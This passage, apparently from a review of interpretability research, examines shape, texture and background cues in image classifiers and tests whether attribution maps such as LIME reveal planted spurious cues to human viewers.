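Geirhos and colleagues then trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class. Its shape bias rose to 81%. This kind of network's preference for texture therefore depends heavily on the training images and is not built in.

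The formula for shape bias leaves out every answer that matches neither cue. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a network with 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers gets the same shape bias as one with 80% and 20%. Shape bias also depends on which answers are permitted. When any ImageNet class was permitted, convolutional networks' answers matched the shape in 4% of the conflict images, the texture in 21% and neither in the other 75%, which gives a shape bias of about 16%. When Kim and colleagues restricted the answers to preselected classes, 20% matched the shape and 30% the texture, which gives a shape bias of 40%.

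The human figure has a similar weakness. When Kim and colleagues asked people to identify the shapes and textures in these images, their agreement was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. If many of the textures are hard to make out, people will choose the shape more often even if they don't prefer shapes in ordinary photographs.

### Weakening one cue at a time

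Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute that convolutional networks have a general texture bias. They note that the style transfer used to make conflict images copies colours and pieces of contour along with texture. The transferred style also covers both the object and the background, so the texture class takes up more of the image than the shape class. Participants in the original experiment answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have steered them towards shape.

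Their own experiment weakened one property at a time in 800 ordinary photographs from 16 categories, instead of putting cues in conflict. To disrupt the overall shape, they cut each photograph into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6-by-6 grid, with pieces about 37 pixels wide, also broke up local shapes such as a face. To weaken texture, they used a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but largely spares strong edges. To remove colour, they converted the photographs to greyscale. Twenty people saw the images for 200 milliseconds each and chose from written category names. No one saw two versions of the same photograph.

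The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and networks kept.

| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
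| CLIP vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this reliance. The 6-by-6 shuffle reduced performance most for both people and networks, but the basic ResNet-50's performance fell far more than people's.

Part of that gap comes from the scoring. A network's answer counted only if its probability exceeded 0.5, while people's answers had no threshold. Without the threshold, the basic ResNet-50 kept 36% under the 6-by-6 shuffle instead of 28%, which is still less than half the human figure. Shuffling also creates straight edges between the pieces, which may disrupt networks more than people.

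### Why the two experiments can disagree

A network can prefer one cue to another without needing either. For example, a network might give an animal 3 points for its texture and 2 for its shape, and recognise an animal that has at least 2 points. When the cues conflict, as in a cat with elephant skin, texture always wins by 3 points to 2, so the network's shape bias is zero. But if either cue is removed from an ordinary photograph of a cat, the network still recognises the cat from the other, so the suppression experiment would show that it depends on neither.

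The two teams also define shape and texture differently. Geirhos and colleagues count a picture of many bottles side by side as a texture, although each bottle has a shape. Burgert and colleagues count such small contours as local shape. A network that responds to eyes, claws and tufts of fur regardless of their arrangement could therefore look texture-biased in one experiment and reliant on local shape in the other.

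The changes may also differ in strength. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, the 6-by-6 shuffle preserved about 18% of the edge structure, whereas bilateral filtering preserved about 52% of the texture. Shuffling could have reduced accuracy more simply because it changed the image more.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for this. They described each image by a fixed set of handcrafted features and measured how well these separate the 16 categories. If J is the spread between categories divided by the spread within them, the damage done by a change to the images is

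SDI = 1 − J(changed) / J(original)

If a change lowers J from 4 to 3, the Semantic Degradation Index (SDI) is 0.25. Jiang and colleagues compared blurring, which weakens texture, with a smooth warp, which disrupts shape. At similar SDI values, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping, which suggests that they rely more on texture than shape.

But matching the damage probably does not fully explain the reversal, because Jiang and colleagues also replaced shuffling with warping and the bilateral filter with Gaussian blur. Their pilot test used one fixed setting for each change and did not match them by SDI, yet the order had already reversed for ResNet-50, which kept 64% of its accuracy after blurring and 72% after warping. Gaussian blur also damages contours more than a bilateral filter does, so some of the loss that Jiang and colleagues attribute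 to texture may come from damage to shape.

Older convolutional networks appear to depend more than people do on fine, local detail, whether that detail is called texture or shape. This finding is better supported than the broader claims that convolutional networks use texture or that they use shape, neither of which is safe as a general statement.

### Vision transformers and vision-language models

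Changing the architecture does not by itself make a classifier use shape as people do. In Burgert and colleagues' table, the ordinary vision transformer is close to the ResNet-50 with modern training, while the CLIP transformer, which learned from images paired with text, comes closest to people. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) similarly reports that guidance from language during training shifted networks from texture towards shape on a small set of conflict images.

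A stricter test of shape keeps the pieces of an image and changes only their arrangement. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) used an image generator to make pairs of pictures from the same 16 square pieces. For example, the pieces show a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. A model scores only if it names both animals correctly. With nine categories, random guessing would achieve this for about 1 in 81 pairs.

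ViT-B/16, a transformer trained on ImageNet labels, solved 23.6% of the pairs. A SigLIP transformer of the same size and almost the same ImageNet accuracy, but trained with text, solved 77.8%. DINOv2, which learned from images without labels, solved 61.1%. Its score fell sharply when Doshi and colleagues restricted its middle layers so that each part of the image received information only from nearby parts, so the model combines information from distant parts. Training on repainted photographs, which had raised shape bias so much, barely improved results on the anagrams, so a high shape bias may mean only that a network has become worse at using texture.

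The anagrams are paintings in a plain style, so they show what a model can do with arrangement but not how much it uses arrangement in photographs. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) has the same limit. In that study, the internal features of several transformers still distinguished objects from their surroundings when the textures were random. Shape was enough for that task, but the models may still use texture when it is available.

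The cues used by vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, can depend on the question. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, gave such models the conflict images from 2018 and asked which of the 16 categories fitted best. Their shape bias ranged from 53% to 74%, compared with 22% for ResNet-50 and 96% for humans. Rewording the prompt moved one model's shape bias between 49% and 72% with little effect on accuracy. The models tested, which include GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, are old, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones. But the result suggests that a map for a vision-language model explains its answer to one wording of the question, and that with another wording the model could use a different cue in the same region.

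### Swapping the background

A classifier can also use cues outside the object, like the snow behind the wolves. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, measured this by cutting objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasting them onto other backgrounds. They used nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle, so random guessing would be right 11% of the time. The results below are for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

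| Image | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original photograph | 96.2% |
| Object on a background from the same class | 82.3% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 76.3% |
| Background alone | 17.8% |

The effect of the background is 6 percentage points, the difference between objects pasted onto random backgrounds and objects pasted onto backgrounds that suit them. The difference between the random backgrounds and the original photographs is 20 points, but 14 of these appear even when the new background suits the object, and probably come from rough cut edges and other traces of the editing.

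How much a classifier relies on the background depends on its training. A ResNet-50 trained only on the nine broad classes lost 14.3 points instead of 6, and classified 43.6% of images correctly from the background alone. Xiao and colleagues tested whether having fewer classes or fewer training images explained the greater reliance, but neither accounted for much of it.

Xiao and colleagues also counted the images that a network classified correctly in the original but incorrectly with a random background. For a network trained on the unedited photographs of the nine classes, these made up about 35% of the test images. They say that these images require the background. The 35% is probably an overestimate, because pasting alone causes errors and each object had only one random background. In a separate search for the worst background for each object, they found that 87.5% of objects had at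 least one that made a network answer with the background's class. Although this shows that a background can easily mislead a network, it doesn't measure how often that happens in ordinary photographs.

Xiao and colleagues infer that networks use backgrounds more than people do, because people can recognise most of the objects without them. But they did not test people, and people who do not need a background to recognise an object may still use it when it is there, as the recognition tests with scenes suggested.

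Unlike LIME's masking, swapping in a different background can add evidence for another class as well as remove evidence for the right one. A plain background avoids this but makes the image unusual. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) places objects on black, white and random-noise backgrounds, which makes it possible to check whether a result depends on the background chosen.

### Classifiers that see only small patches

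Some classifiers do well without using the arrangement of parts. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built networks called BagNets, which score every small square of the image separately and average the results. With squares of 33 by 33 pixels, the right class was among the top five for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs. With squares of 17 by 17 pixels, the figure was 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet's. A BagNet would give a higher bicycle score to an image of five loose wheels than to a normal photograph of a bicycle.

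A BagNet often treated patches showing fingers against a greenish background as evidence for a tench, a large fish, which would surprise a person. It did so because many of the tench photographs show an angler holding up the catch. A LIME map could reveal this cue, since the fingers and the fish are in different parts of the image. The map would be less informative if a BagNet recognised a dog from scattered tufts of fur, because it would highlight the dog, as people would expect.

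BagNets also come close to LIME's assumption that a classifier adds up separate contributions from patches of the image. Hiding two superpixels changes the class scores, before they are converted to probabilities, by exactly the sum of the two separate effects, provided that no square overlaps both. LIME's formula could therefore have a high R², but this would not show whether the network recognises objects as people do.

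BagNets prove that small patches contain enough information to classify most ImageNet photographs, but they don't prove that ordinary networks use only this information. To see whether an ordinary network behaves similarly, Brendel and Bethge tested VGG-16 on images with their local textures preserved but their overall shape scrambled. Its accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found many of these images much harder to recognise. However, the scrambling method was designed to preserve statistics of VGG's internal features, which may have favoured the network.

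They also masked patches one at a time and then together, and compared the sum of the separate effects with the joint effect. In VGG-16, masking one part of the image had little influence on the effect of masking another part more than 30 pixels away. Deeper, more accurate networks showed more interaction. A BagNet scored near chance on Doshi and colleagues' anagrams, as expected for a model that ignores how parts are arranged. Models that do well on the anagrams must therefore use something that BagNets lack.

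### Testing the cue in one highlighted region

All these experiments report averages over many images, which can be a poor guide to the single prediction that a LIME map explains. When Burgert and colleagues analysed the 1,000 ImageNet classes separately, classification depended more on local shape than on texture for 88% of them, but unusually little on local shape for some, including zebras, corn and stone walls. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) also finds that choices between shape and texture vary considerably from one object to another. Networks trained on medical images tended to depend more on colour than those trained on everyday photographs, so colour would be worth testing first in a map of a blood cell or a lymph node.

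Researchers can apply the same changes to a single highlighted region. In the four-patch dog photograph, the "dog" score falls from 0.80 to 0.30 when grey replaces the head, and LIME gives the head a score of 0.5. One test cuts the head into small squares and shuffles them, which keeps the fur and colours but puts the eyes, ears and muzzle in the wrong places. A second test blurs the original head until the fur looks smooth but the arrangement of the features is still visible. The table shows what would happen with four imaginary classifiers.

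| Head | Uses fur texture | Uses arrangement | Either is enough | Needs both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Scrambled | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Blurred | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Scrambled and blurred | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Replaced with grey | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

LIME compares only the intact head with the grey one, so it produces the same map for all four. Testing the scrambled and blurred versions distinguishes them and takes only three more queries. If the score stayed at 0.80 even after both changes, the classifier would have to be using something that both changes preserve, such as the colour of the head.

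Real scores will usually fall somewhere in between, and no change to the image isolates one cue perfectly. Scrambling adds edges between the squares. A smooth warp like Jiang and colleagues' moves the parts without cutting them, so a large drop under both would be better evidence that the classifier uses the arrangement of parts. The size of the squares also matters, because an eye that fits inside one square survives the scrambling. In Burgert and colleagues' measurements, a typical Gaussian blur removed about a third of the edge structure and still left 35% of the texture. A bilateral filter did less damage to edges but left more of the texture, so both filters are worth trying.

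To find out whether people use the same cue as the classifier, researchers would need to show them the same altered photographs, with a different group seeing each version. If scrambling the head made it unrecognisable to people but left the classifier's score unchanged, people and the classifier would be using different cues in the same region, even if the LIME map closely matched the area people had marked.

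The result depends on the rest of the photograph, because a second dog could keep the score high. A classifier may also rely on texture instead once the arrangement is gone. The test shows which cues the classifier can do without in this photograph, but not how much each one contributed when all were present.

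## Experiments with planted cues, and whether people notice them

For most photographs, nobody knows which cues a classifier uses, so researchers can't check whether a map highlights them. One solution is to plant an irrelevant cue, such as a watermark, in the training images of one class and confirm that the trained classifier relies on it. Researchers then test whether the maps highlight the cue, and whether people who see the maps realise that the classifier is using it. These are separate tests, because a viewer may see a highlighted watermark without realising that it affects the classification.

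### Wolves, huskies and snow

In the best-known experiment of this kind, which used LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They chose the 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier was a logistic regression, a simple linear model, with inputs from an early layer of Inception. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light area at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, pose or position.

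The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions but no explanations. Eight predictions were correct, but a wolf without snow was labeled a husky and a husky on snow was labeled a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it distinguished the animals. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered the same questions. Three evaluators independently judged whether each student had named snow, the background or something equivalent, and the majority judgment was used.

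| | Before LIME | After LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Chance is very unlikely to explain the change in the second row, because at least 13 students named snow only after seeing the explanations and at most two can have changed in the opposite direction. Chance is harder to rule out for the fall in trust, because the totals don't show how many students changed their minds each way. If seven lost trust and none gained it, a sign test gives about a 2% probability of a split at least this uneven by chance. If ten lost trust and three gained it, the probability is about 9%. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small.

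Neither calculation shows that LIME caused the change. The same students answered twice, and by the second time they had already studied the photographs. Repeating a question can also suggest that the first answer was wrong. To separate these effects from LIME's, the experiment would have needed another group that saw the photographs twice without explanations, or with a different kind of map.

Students could also work out the rule by comparing the backgrounds of the photographs, because snow accounts for all ten of the classifier's answers, including both mistakes. Nearly half had already named snow before they saw LIME's maps, although they all suggested other patterns too, so for these students LIME confirmed a suspicion.

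Another limitation is that the experiment's only classifier was deliberately bad, so losing trust was always the right response. If LIME's maps made people suspicious of every classifier, the results would look the same. In a separate experiment with text, Ribeiro and colleagues asked people to choose the better of two classifiers using explanations from either LIME or a simpler method, with 100 participants for each setting. People did well with both methods and somewhat better with LIME, so a simpler method might also have been enough to expose the snow.

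Snow is an unusually easy cue to spot because it is large, familiar and separate from the animal. But "snow" is only approximately right, since the classifier also responded to other light areas. A student who named snow as the cue might wrongly expect the classifier to recognize a husky on pale sand.

### Whether maps mark the cue

The wolf experiment did not measure how often LIME's maps marked the snow. Zhou, Booth and colleagues, including Ribeiro, tested this for several other cues in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021), with LIME as one of five methods.

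In one experiment, researchers took photographs of similar bird species and labelled each one by coin toss. They then altered only the photographs with a positive label, by adding a watermark, a stripe of random noise or a stripe of shifted colours, dimming the centre, or blurring the edge. The bird no longer gave any information about the label, so a classifier could do better than guessing only by using the alteration. Of the 100 networks they trained, 70 reached over 95% accuracy.

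For these networks, a good map should put nearly all its scores inside the region that the alteration can affect. Zhou and colleagues measured the share

share = Σ |sᵢ| over pixels in the region / Σ |sᵢ| over all pixels

where sᵢ is the score of pixel i. A perfect map has a share of 1, and a random map has a share equal to the fraction of the image that the region covers.

None of the five methods consistently came close to a share of 100%. A gradient-based version of SHAP did best, averaging 69% when the region covered 40% of the image, which is about halfway between a random map and a perfect one. Its results depended strongly on the type of alteration, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that it would be hard to trust on ordinary data.

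This measure is strict for LIME, which gives every pixel in a patch the same score. If only half of a patch lies inside the region, LIME gets a share of 50% even when it correctly identifies that patch as the only important one. Some of the cues would also have been hard for LIME to find, because Zhou and colleagues used the library's defaults, which replace a hidden patch with its mean colour. This removes the noise and the watermark, but it may leave the dimming, colour shift and blur partly in place. The mean colour of a dimmed patch is just as dim, the mean colour of a patch with shifted colours keeps much of the shift, and a flat patch has no more detail than a blurred one.

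People most need a map for less visible alterations, but no method found these reliably. Zhou and colleagues varied the watermark's font size from 7 to 15 pixels and the strength of the other alterations similarly. They point out that LIME's segmentation may miss a faint mark. A patch that contains the mark can still get a high score, but if it also contains part of a wing, a viewer will probably think the wing matters.

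In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues made the bird partly useful by keeping the original label with probability r and reversing it otherwise. A classifier that used only the bird could then be right at most a fraction r of the time, while one that used the watermark could be right every time. Guessing would give 0.5. The Shapley value of the watermark for the classifier's accuracy is therefore at least

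½ · [ (1 − 0.5) + (1 − r) ] = ½ · (1.5 − r)

The watermark and the rest of the image have a combined value of 0.5, so the watermark's share is at least 1.5 − r. With r = 0.8, it should get at least 70% of the credit. The share of credit SHAP gave the watermark fell as r rose, as expected, but the other alterations showed no such trend. This is weaker evidence against the methods than the first experiment, because the formula divides up accuracy over many images, whereas a map explains a single prediction.

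### Cues that are missing from the image

The methods often found a watermark more easily when it was present than when the classifier relied on its absence. If a classifier answers "negative" because there is no watermark, a correct map should mark where one would have appeared. LIME can hide a watermark, but its replacements are very unlikely to create one. Hiding patches of an unmarked photograph therefore hardly changes the score, and the highlighted patches may be little more than noise. Zhou and colleagues warn that maps can mislead people about why a classifier answers "negative".

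*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that misclassified a sheep as a cow because of a planted cue, a red patch in some of its training images. The test photograph had no patch, so Grad-CAM could not reveal the cause. A method that traced the prediction back to the most influential training images did reveal it. LIME, likewise, can reveal a planted cue only when it is run on an image that contains the cue.

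### Backgrounds as planted cues

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) also tested LIME in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*. They trained a network on images that showed every bird against the sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network could then distinguish images of sky and bamboo forest without animals with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds.

Adebayo and colleagues compared each method's maps with two references, using structural similarity (SSIM), which measures how alike two pictures look and equals 1 when they are identical. The first reference marked the whole background and none of the animal. LIME scored 0.59, and the other 14 methods scored between 0.06 and 0.70. The second reference weighted the background by the method's own map of the same background without an animal. On this reference, LIME scored 0.88 and the others scored between 0.78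 and 0.98. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods identified the background.

The high scores on the second reference are weaker evidence than they seem, because they partly measure whether a method produces similar maps of the same background with and without an animal. A method can do that even if its maps depend little on the classifier. Guided Backpropagation scored 0.82, although the test with random weights had shown that its maps hardly depend on the network's upper layers.

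Zhou and colleagues object to the first reference as well. They trained a network on the same images and found that it could classify them accurately from the animal alone or from the background alone. A map that highlights the dog could therefore be correct. Cutting out the animal also leaves its outline in the background, so a network that classifies from the background alone might still be using the dog's shape. Assigning the labels at random avoids these problems because only the planted cue can then predict the label.

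### False alarms

An explanation method that always highlights watermarks would do well in tests where the classifier uses them. To detect this flaw, researchers also have to apply the method to a classifier that ignores the watermark. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran this check on four gradient-based methods, but not on LIME, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*.

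Researchers added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to one class of X-rays or dog photographs. To check whether a network relied on the cue, they added it to images from other classes and counted how many the network assigned to the cue's class. They called a network spurious if more than 85% switched, and normal if fewer than 10% switched for every cue. They then compared explanation maps of tagged images with a reference that marked only the tag. The table shows the average structural similarity (SSIM) for networks that used the tag and for networks that ignored it.

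| Method | Hands, used | Hands, ignored | Knees, used | Knees, ignored | Dogs, used | Dogs, ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The differences are often small. For dogs, the plain gradient maps resembled the tag-only reference more closely when the network ignored the tag than when it used it. A person who saw a highlighted tag would have little reason to conclude that the network was using it.

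The reference may be too strict, because a network that changes its answer when a tag appears may still use the bones too. But this can't explain why maps for networks that didn't use the tag were so similar to it. A tag has sharp edges, which these methods may pick up regardless of what the network uses. *Feature salience* (2026) argues that explanations highlight conspicuous features rather than those that are informative for the task. It tests five methods, again without LIME, and compares them with an edge filter that doesn't use the classifier. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) also found that some methods are more likely than others to wrongly mark features as important.

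LIME should give fewer false alarms of this kind, since hiding a tag that the classifier ignores should barely change the classifier's score. But the flat replacement could affect that score, and the default display may highlight the tag even if LIME gives it a tiny weight. Running LIME on one network that uses the tag and another that ignores it would show whether LIME avoids these false alarms.

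Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before anyone relies on an explanation method, developers train a classifier that must use a known feature and check that the method highlights it. A method that finds one planted cue may still miss others that are fainter or spread over the whole image. *AttributionLab* (2023) uses entirely synthetic settings so that the right answer is known, but says they may seem primitive compared with real images and networks. Such a trial also offers little protection against deception, because a developer can build a classifier that misleads LIME and other masking methods.

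### When viewers don't know what to look for

In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sold dog-breed classifiers. The participants saw photographs, the classifier's answers and maps from one of three gradient methods, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the classifier for sale. The median ratings for the three methods were 4, 4 and 3 for a normal classifier, and 2, 2 and 3 for one that relied on the background. Most participants noticed that the second classifier's maps did not highlight what they expected, but some recommended it anyway. Participants rejected classifiers with obviously wrong answers more firmly, and gave the answers rather than the maps as their main reason.

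The participants may have relied on the model's answers because they could recognise the dogs themselves. Adebayo and colleagues note that people might behave differently in a task they know nothing about, where they can't tell which answers are wrong.

In their 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues tested 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They warned one randomly chosen group about possible spurious cues and gave the other no warning. In a control condition, people saw only the classifier's answers. The explanations came from SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image; TCAV, which measures the effect of a user-specified concept; or a method that finds influential training images. The table gives the median recommendation, again from 1 to 5.

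| Explanation | Normal, no warning | Normal, warning | Spurious, no warning | Spurious, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation was effective without a warning, and that with a warning, only TCAV led people to reject the spurious classifier. That is right if "effective" means leading people to reject that classifier, but SmoothGrad did have some effect. Without a warning, people who saw its maps rated the spurious classifier one point lower than the normal one, while people without explanations rated both the same. The influential training images lowered the ratings of both classifiers equally.

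This experiment had a normal classifier and a control group, which the wolf experiment lacked, and its results are less favourable to maps. It doesn't directly contradict the wolf result, because it used different explanations and a different task. Students in the wolf experiment were also asked how the classifier worked, which may have encouraged them to look for a rule.

Adebayo and colleagues also argue from automated comparisons that maps fail to reveal an unknown cue. They compared maps from spurious and normal networks on images without the tag, reasoning that very similar maps would give a user no warning. But for three of the four methods, the maps did differ: the average SSIM was only 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak similarity or just above it on their own scale. This difference would not necessarily warn a user, because separately trained networks usually produce somewhat different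 maps, and someone inspecting a single network has no normal copy for comparison.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disagrees with the general conclusion and argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious cues. It proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on this task. But even if a difference is measurable, people still have to notice it and interpret it correctly.

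A warning can make a bad cue much easier to notice. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) tells its participants about the wolves and snow before asking them to mark suspicious concepts in two classifiers. Their answers can show whether people recognise a bad cue once they know what kind of fault to expect, but not whether they would have looked for one without the warning.

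### Predicting the classifier's answers

Researchers can ask people to predict what a classifier will do, instead of asking whether they trust it. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 people online for such an experiment, and 723 passed the checks for inclusion. Each person studied five images with the classifier's answers, predicted its answers for seven new ones, then repeated this twice with other images. Some saw attribution maps while learning, but nobody saw maps during the tests, so participants had to learn a rule that worked on new images.

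One group saw no maps. Another saw maps of conspicuous areas, made without the classifier, to test whether any highlighting would make people pay more attention. Each person saw only one type of map, which avoids the problem of asking the same people twice. The table gives average accuracy over the three tests, and each figure is based on about 30 people.

| Map | Wolf or husky | Two families of leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
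|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Made without the classifier | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Gradient | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 71.1% | 83.4% | 58.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| Gradient times input | 65.7% | 79.6% | 56.7% |
| Occlusion | 74.9% | 82.6% | 55.4% |

The wolf classifier again relied on snow and grass, and its answers were wrong for half of the images, so recognizing the animals did not help people predict its answers. Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad significantly improved people's predictions. By the last test, people who had seen Grad-CAM maps predicted about six of the seven answers, while people who had seen none predicted between four and five. The maps made without the classifier did not help, so extra attention doesn't explain the improvement.

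These results support Ribeiro and colleagues' claim that maps can reveal the snow, although LIME was not among the methods tested. Occlusion was the tested method closest to LIME. LIME's maps would probably have been similar to occlusion's in this task, since hiding the snow should lower the "wolf" score whether or not other patches are visible.

Maps from Gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients also gave significant improvements on the leaf task, which most people find difficult. The two plant families were hard to tell apart by overall shape, and Colin and colleagues suggest that the maps directed people to details such as the veins and the edge of the leaf.

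No method helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues had chosen the two species because a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet often confused them, and they again used equal numbers of its right and wrong answers. Most averages were lower with maps than without, but the differences were not statistically significant. With so few people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit.

### Why snow is easier than foxes

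A map shows where the evidence is but not what it is. For the wolves, the location was almost enough. Once people noticed that the background was highlighted, they could see that it contained snow in one class and grass in the other, and apply that simple rule to new photographs. A map that highlights a fox's ears isn't enough to predict the classifier's answer, because both species have ears.

Colin and colleagues tested this explanation by measuring how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. The maps helped less when the regions were more similar, and the regions for the foxes were very similar. The correlation was strong, but it covers only three pairs of classes, which also differed in other ways. For example, the wolf classifier followed a single rule that accounted for its mistakes, while the fox classifier's mistakes may have had many causes. Five or even fifteen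 examples might be too few for people to learn those causes, whatever the maps showed.

Low faithfulness does not seem to explain why the maps failed for foxes. Colin and colleagues measured faithfulness with a deletion test and found no pattern that could account for the failure. In the other two tasks, the methods that helped people least were among the best on that test. The complexity of the maps didn't explain the failure either.

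Maps can help people predict errors that come from a bias visible in the maps. Half of the wolf classifier's answers were errors of this kind, and people predicted them better after seeing maps. Without such a bias, maps help little, because the highlighted region can look reasonable even when the prediction is wrong, as with the guitar's fretboard.

Adebayo and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment by Alqaraawi and others that had a similar result. Maps made by layer-wise relevance propagation helped people understand a network better, but were of limited use for predicting its answers to new images.

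### Classifying images with a map's help

People might also use a map to decide whether to accept a classifier's answer. Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested whether maps help with this, using ImageNet photographs and pictures of dog breeds, including images altered to fool the classifier. Overall, maps helped people no more than seeing the most similar training images did. For the dog breeds, people using the classifier and its maps did worse than the classifier alone.

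That comparison shows that adding a person and a map to a good classifier can lower accuracy. It doesn't prove that the maps made people less accurate, because people may do worse than the classifier by rejecting some of its correct answers, with or without a map. The maps' scores on automated tests were also a poor guide to how well people did with them, which agrees with Colin and colleagues' result.

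*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate whether a saliency map gave them enough information to understand a decision and whether it made them trust the classification. A convincing map could get high ratings on both even if the classifier used a hospital tag.

*Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) showed 200 people heatmaps for photographs that each contained at least two objects. Participants chose which of two objects the heatmap referred to, then rated their confidence before learning the correct answer. The study excluded people who failed on one especially clear heatmap, so its results apply to people who can read an easy one. A correct answer shows that a participant understood which object the heatmap marked, but not whether they knew which feature of it the classifier used.
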